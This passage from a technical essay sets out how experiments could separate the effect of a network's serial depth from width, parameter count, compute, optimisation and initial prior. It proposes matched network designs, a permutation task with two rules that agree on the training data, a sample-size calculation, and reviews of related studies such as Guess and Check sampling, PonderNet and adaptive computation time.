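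In experiments, Davidovich and Ringel found signs of capture for sorting, for matching short strings, and for finding what followed an earlier occurrence of a token. They found none for parsing sentences with a formal grammar, which the *T*² limit says can't be captured. Transformers also failed to capture two graph problems that the limit allows: finding the shortest path between two points, and finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that must be cut to separate them. In case the networks were too shallow, they also tried 40 layers, but still found no capture.

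## What experiment would isolate the effect of serial depth?

When researchers add layers to a network, five other things can change:

- unique parameters, because every new layer has its own weights
- width, because keeping the total number of weights fixed means making the layers narrower
- compute, because every extra layer application takes more operations
- ease of optimisation, because training may find good weights less reliably in a deeper network
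- the function prior at initialisation, which is how likely a network with random weights is to compute each function

Any of these could explain a difference in test error, so isolating the effect of serial depth requires several comparisons, each holding different factors fixed, and test data that show which rule a network has learned.

### Equal training is not enough

Two networks given the same training can still differ in size, which makes the effect of depth hard to isolate. *Effective Does Not Mean Useful* (2026) started from a language model with 12 layers and a width of 768, and either widened it to 1,152 or deepened it to 18 layers. All the models trained on the same amount of the same text. Deepening lowered the loss more per added weight. But widening added about 106 million weights and deepening only about 42 million, by the usual estimate of 12*Ld*² for *L* layers of width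 *d*. Extra weights usually bring diminishing returns, so the deeper model might have gained more per added weight even if depth itself made no difference.

Optimisation problems can also look like an effect of depth. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured how long networks take to generalise after they have fitted the training data. Plain two-layer networks eventually generalised in 4 of 5 runs and plain four-layer networks in none, but eight-layer networks with shortcut connections and normalisation generalised in 3 of 5. Depth alone therefore does not explain why the four-layer networks failed.

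Initial weights matter too. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) cites an experiment in which a network with specially prepared initial weights learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples, while the same architecture with ordinary random weights needed about 20,000. If adding layers changes which functions random weights tend to compute, that change could affect learning even if the extra serial steps don't.

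An experimenter can test for this by changing the prior without changing the depth. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the activation function to reduce error on data that the network had not trained on. For image classification, the result closely resembled ReLU or a smooth variant of it. For tables of data and for predicting numbers, functions that favoured more complex solutions worked better. If a similar adjustment to a deeper network removed its disadvantage, the prior would be a more likely cause than the number of steps.

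A related experiment suggests that a hard limit may help only if the prior is weak. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of their paper on random weights, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) made learners discard every function above a chosen complexity. Errors were lowest when this cap equalled the complexity of the true function. Raising the cap steadily increased the errors of a learner with no preference among functions, but hardly affected a network with a strong simplicity bias. The cap was on description length, so nobody knows whether a cap on serial steps would behave the same way.

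### Six networks instead of two

No single comparison can hold everything else fixed, because the total amount of computation is the number of steps multiplied by the average amount of computation per step. In a standard transformer of width *d* that applies *S* layers, counting repeats, each token takes about

24*Sd*² operations.

Each of a layer's 12*d*² weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so changing *S* must also change the width, the compute or both. An experimenter can compare several networks, chosen so that each confound is absent from at least one comparison.

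| Network | Width | Unique weights | Layers in sequence | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 512 | 6.3 million | 2 | 12.6 million |
| 8 layers | 256 | 6.3 million | 8 | 12.6 million |
| 32 layers | 128 | 6.3 million | 32 | 12.6 million |
| 2-layer block, run 4 times | 512 | 6.3 million | 8 | 50.3 million |
| 8 layers | 512 | 25.2 million | 8 | 50.3 million |
| 8 layers, in 2 groups of 4 side by side | 512 | 25.2 million | 2 | 50.3 million |

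The first three networks have the same number of weights and almost the same compute, but get narrower as they get deeper. Running the two-layer block four times instead of once keeps the weights and width fixed but takes four times the compute. The last two networks have the same weights, width and compute, and differ only in whether four layers run one after another or side by side. This last comparison comes closest to changing serial depth alone, although each step of the side-by-side version does four times as much work.

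If the network with fewer serial steps did better in all three comparisons, neither width nor compute could easily explain the result. Comparing the looped block with the eight distinct layers of width 512 would show the effect of extra weights at the same serial depth. But looping may also make training easier. *SMELT* (2026), a study of looped language models, suggests that a shared layer learns partly from its later uses, which give it a more direct training signal because they are closer to the output.

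The inputs should be short and use few different symbols. By the formula Petty and colleagues use, attention adds about 2*Lnd* operations per token for an input of *n* tokens. With 24 tokens, this adds less than 2% to the operations in any of the first three networks. With 1,024 tokens, it would add 17% in the two-layer network and 67% in the 32-layer one. At a width of 512, a vocabulary of 30,000 words would need a table of 15 million weights, more than twice the 6.3 million in the layers of each of the first four networks.

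### Two rules that agree on the training data

The test needs two rules that are about equally long to describe but take different numbers of serial steps. The five cups from the discussion of permutations provide such a pair. Each input is a string of As and Bs, and the network has to say where the cup that starts in position 1 ends up. Under both rules, A moves the cup one place to the right, or from position 5 back to 1. The rules differ only in what B does:

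- **Rotation rule:** B moves the cup two places to the right, so it follows 1→3→5→2→4→1.
- **Scrambling rule:** B moves the cup along 1→3→5→4→2→1.

Under the rotation rule, the order of the letters doesn't matter, so a network can add the number of As to twice the number of Bs and take the remainder after division by 5. This takes the same few steps for a string of any length. Under the scrambling rule, A and B are the two permutations from Barrington's construction, so the result depends on the order of the letters, and nobody knows a method of practical size that handles strings of every length in a fixed number of steps.

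| String | Rotation rule | Scrambling rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA | 4 | 4 | Training |
| AB | 4 | 1 | Test |
| AAB | 5 | 5 | Training |
| ABA | 5 | 2 | Test |

The experiment itself would use longer strings, perhaps of 24 letters. The two rules agree on about a fifth of random strings, and the networks train only on those. On the remaining strings, each of a network's answers matches the rotation rule, the scrambling rule or neither. A run counts as following a rule if, say, at least 90% of its answers there match that rule.

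The rules are similar in other ways. Each is a table of ten moves, and only three moves differ. Under both rules, changing any one letter changes the answer, so the rules are equally smooth. But the rotation rule's answers form a more regular list, so a network's bias towards short descriptions might favour it.

A second pair of rules could test for this by replacing the rotation rule with an arbitrary table that gives an answer for each possible number of Bs, from 0 to 24. The table takes about 58 bits to describe, while the scrambling rule's two permutations take about 14. If a network still learned the table, the shallower rule, a preference for shorter descriptions would not explain it. The test should use only counts that are common in training, because networks that count often fail on counts they haven't seen.

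The experimenter also has to check that each network can learn the scrambling rule when the training data include all kinds of strings. If a network can't, its failure to follow the rule in the main test isn't evidence about its inductive bias. Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments suggest that a width of 512 and about six layers are enough for 24 permutations, so the deeper networks of that width can probably learn the rule, but the two-layer one probably can't.

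The same runs can test whether a depth limit helps networks generalise. If the limit makes more networks follow the rotation rule, it lowers error on tasks where that rule is true and raises it on tasks where the scrambling rule is true.

### How many runs are needed?

Networks that start from different random weights can learn different rules, so the result for each design is a percentage of runs. Suppose 80% of shallow networks and 60% of deep ones follow the rotation rule. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs

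*n* = (1.96 √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.2² ≈ 81.2,

or 82 runs of each design. (The 0.7 is the average of the two percentages, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution.) The six networks would take 492 runs. Telling 60% from 70% would take about 356 runs of each.

Published comparisons often use far fewer networks. In the grokking study, 3 of 5 eight-layer networks generalised and none of the 5 four-layer networks did. If depth had no effect, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still occur about one time in six.

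### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the rotation rule is the true one. Four explanations for a shallow network's success then make different predictions about the other networks.

| Explanation | 8 layers in sequence instead of side by side | Block run 4 times instead of once | 8 distinct layers instead of the loop | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer serial steps help | More errors | More errors | No difference | The gap remains when all networks fit the training data equally well |
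| Fewer weights help | No difference | No difference | More errors | The gap shrinks with more training data |
| Deeper networks are harder to train | More errors | More errors | Perhaps more errors | The gap shrinks with better training settings |
| The architecture happens to suit the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | Depends on the task | The order of the networks changes even between tasks that need equally few steps |

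The first and third explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that extra steps do harm. Each network therefore needs its own search for good training settings, and the results should include runs that never fitted the training data. Testing the fourth explanation requires several shallow tasks. The U-shaped curve in linear convolutional networks, for example, came from the way those networks treated the edges of an image.

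### Removing the optimiser

Another way to rule out optimisation is to use networks that haven't been trained. In a method called Guess and Check, researchers draw random weights until a network fits the training data, then test it on new data. If depth has the same effect on these networks as on trained ones, the optimiser is probably not the cause of that effect.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used this method on tasks such as telling handwritten zeros from sevens. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but left the accuracy of the random ones about the same. Adding layers made the random networks worse, and made the trained ones worse or left them unchanged. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the harm from depth to the architecture.

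This is good evidence that fewer layers can help when data are very scarce. The deeper networks also had more weights, but that probably didn't cause their worse results, because widening the random networks added weights too and did no harm. The prior could still be the cause. Random weights fitted the training data less often in the deeper networks, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions.

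The method works only for tiny tasks. A random guess gets all 16 yes-or-no labels right about once in 65,000 tries, and all 32 labels right about once in 4 billion. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images. They don't claim that depth is harmful in general. With five possible answers, even 16 examples would take about 150 billion tries, so the cup task would need yes-or-no answers and very few training strings.

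In a simpler model, depth has the opposite effect. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that fill in a table of numbers from partial measurements. It proves that, for random networks that fit the measurements, generalisation gets worse as width increases and better as depth increases. The depth result covers networks without activation functions, which can't compute anything more when layers are added. Depth must therefore help by changing the prior, so even when depth changes the error, extra serial computation may not be the cause.

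Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a more general bound. Suppose a network of width *w* with *d* layers can explain the data. If we pick weights at random from all those that make a larger network of width *W* with *D* layers fit *n* examples, the error is very probably at most on the order of

*wdWD*/*n*,

ignoring logarithmic factors. With *w* = 10, *d* = 2, *W* = 100 and *D* = 10, the top of the fraction is 20,000, and doubling *D* doubles it. So the guarantee gets weaker as layers are added, but doubling the width weakens it by the same amount. As an upper bound, it also doesn't show that the actual error rises with either.

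The functions found by randomly sampling weights still depend on how the architecture maps weights to functions. Teney and colleagues could reproduce the original Guess and Check results with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no simplicity bias. Random sampling removes the optimiser's bias but keeps the architecture's bias, including any part unrelated to serial steps.

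### Measuring the bias in bits

The two-rule test shows whether depth changes what a network learns. We can express the size of the change in bits using Boopathy and colleagues' measure of the guidance a task requires. This measure is the negative logarithm of the chance that a random hypothesis, here drawn from a broad set of models that fit the training data, reaches a given test error. The task needs another 0.74 bits of guidance if 60% of runs reach the target error and another 0.32 bits if 80% do, so an improvement from 60% to 80% is worth about 0.42 bits.

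For harder tasks, almost no random hypotheses reach the target error. So Boopathy and colleagues train many networks from different starting points, fit a curve to the distribution of their test errors, and use the curve to estimate the probability of a much lower error.

| Task | Bits needed, neural networks | Bits needed, kernel models |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1.0 | 29 |
| MNIST digits | 37.6 | 2,568 |
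| CIFAR-10 photographs | 327.3 | 2,670 |
| Recognising new characters from one example | 1,925.6 | 2,857 |

On MNIST, choosing neural networks over kernel models, which predict from similarity to the training inputs, supplies about 2,500 bits of the guidance the task needs. A depth effect of less than one bit would be tiny by comparison.

The larger figures rely heavily on the fitted curve. A bias of 37.6 bits corresponds to about one hypothesis in 200 billion, and 327 bits to one in 10<sup>98</sup>, so no one could check them directly by sampling. The figures also depend on the set of hypotheses, as the two columns show, so an experimenter would have to score shallow and deep networks against the same set to measure the effect of depth.

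Boopathy and colleagues also scored particular architectures, using error rates from earlier papers. For recognising photographed house numbers, AlexNet scored 67.5 bits and the much deeper DenseNet scored 507.1. This comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because the two networks differ in many other ways and their error rates come from different studies. Several networks scored zero, which means only that random members of the set did at least as well.

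### Charging the network for each step

All the tests so far impose a depth from outside. An experimenter can instead let a network choose how many steps to take and charge it for each one, which creates the kind of preference that speed priors describe. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this with a recurrent network that can update its state several times before answering. The network also learns when to stop, and training minimises

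prediction loss + τ × (a measure of the number of steps),

where τ is the price of a step. At a price of 0.01, two extra steps are worth taking only if they lower the prediction loss by more than about 0.02. The same weights serve every step, so the number of unique parameters hardly changes.

Graves trained 20 networks at each setting of the penalty on computation steps. Every training example was new, so a network could not reach low error by memorising answers alone.

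| Task | Error without extra steps | Error with extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of up to 64 numbers | Almost 40% | Under 5% at prices up to 0.03 |
| Chains of up to 10 logic gates | About 20% | Almost 0 at prices up to 0.01 |
| Sorting up to 15 numbers | About 12% | About 6% at the best price |

On parity and logic, large penalties on extra steps pushed the networks back towards a single step, which removed the benefit of taking more. These results count against a strong preference for few steps, although the extra steps also used more compute. On addition, however, networks learned the task perfectly at every penalty, and those with larger penalties needed fewer training examples. The efficient networks took about one step per digit, so a preference for few steps seems to have helped them find the right procedure sooner on this task.

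Graves didn't test inputs longer than those in training, but Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) did in *PonderNet*. They trained networks to find the parity of 1 to 48 numbers and tested them on 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, while Graves's method did no better than chance. PonderNet also took about five steps on average, nearly twice as many as on inputs of the lengths used in training.

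At each step, PonderNet has some probability of stopping. Its training penalty grows as its stopping times move away from a chosen distribution, rather than simply with the number of steps. In that distribution, the chance of stopping at each step is λ, so the average number of steps is 1/λ. The network failed to learn parity with λ = 0.9, or about one step, but with λ = 0.1, or ten steps, it learned the task and settled on about three. Banino and colleagues argue that minimising the number of steps is not necessarily a good objective, because training also has to encourage longer computations.

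The two methods differ in other ways. Graves's network averages its outputs over all its steps, while PonderNet uses the output from the step at which it stops. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the penalty caused the difference on longer inputs. A cleaner experiment would train one looped block on the two-rule task and vary only the penalty per step.

### The closest published experiments

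Petty and colleagues came closest to the comparison with a fixed number of weights, and they kept compute nearly fixed too. Their deeper models generalised better up to a point. But those models also had narrower layers, several of the checks used only one run of each model, and the test sentences didn't separate a shallow rule from a deep one. Petty and colleagues suggest looped models as a further control but didn't train any.

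Schwethelm and colleagues ran the complementary experiment, varying the number of unique weights while keeping serial depth fixed and compute nearly fixed. This measures how much sharing weights worsens performance, not the effect of serial depth. Their main outcome was the loss on ordinary text.

*What they do when in doubt* (2020) trained networks on data that fitted either of two rules, such as adding or multiplying, and repeated the tests with 1, 3 and 10 layers. In most cases, the number of layers made little difference to which rule a network preferred. For example, transformers preferred a rule based on nested structure at all three depths, while convolutional networks preferred one based on word order. This is evidence against a strong effect of depth. However, the rules were not chosen to differ in serial depth, and the extra layers also added weights.

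*Identity Crisis* (2019) found an effect of depth in networks trained on a single image. A network with three hidden layers and 2.5 million weights behaved less like a simple linear model than one with a single hidden layer and 3.2 million weights. These networks had no activation functions, so the effect can't come from a need for more serial steps.

Two studies of grammar tested whether networks learned a rule based on sentence structure or one based on word order. For instance, a network could turn a statement into a question by moving either the main verb or the first verb, and both rules give the same result on simple sentences. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) found that accuracy rose much faster when extra weights went into more layers than into wider ones. On questions, a narrow, deep model did as well as a wide, shallow one with more weights, and on passive sentences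 it did better. These results favour depth, but the two models also differed in width and total weights.

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) trained models for much longer and found that use of the structural rule first rose and then fell as the models got deeper. The fall is the best support for a depth limit from any of these two-rule tests, since beyond the peak, shallower models learned the intended rule more often. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of serial steps from the effects of the number of weights and the difficulty of training. A looped model with the same number of weights at every depth would remove the difference in weights, and separate training settings for each depth would reduce the difference in training difficulty.
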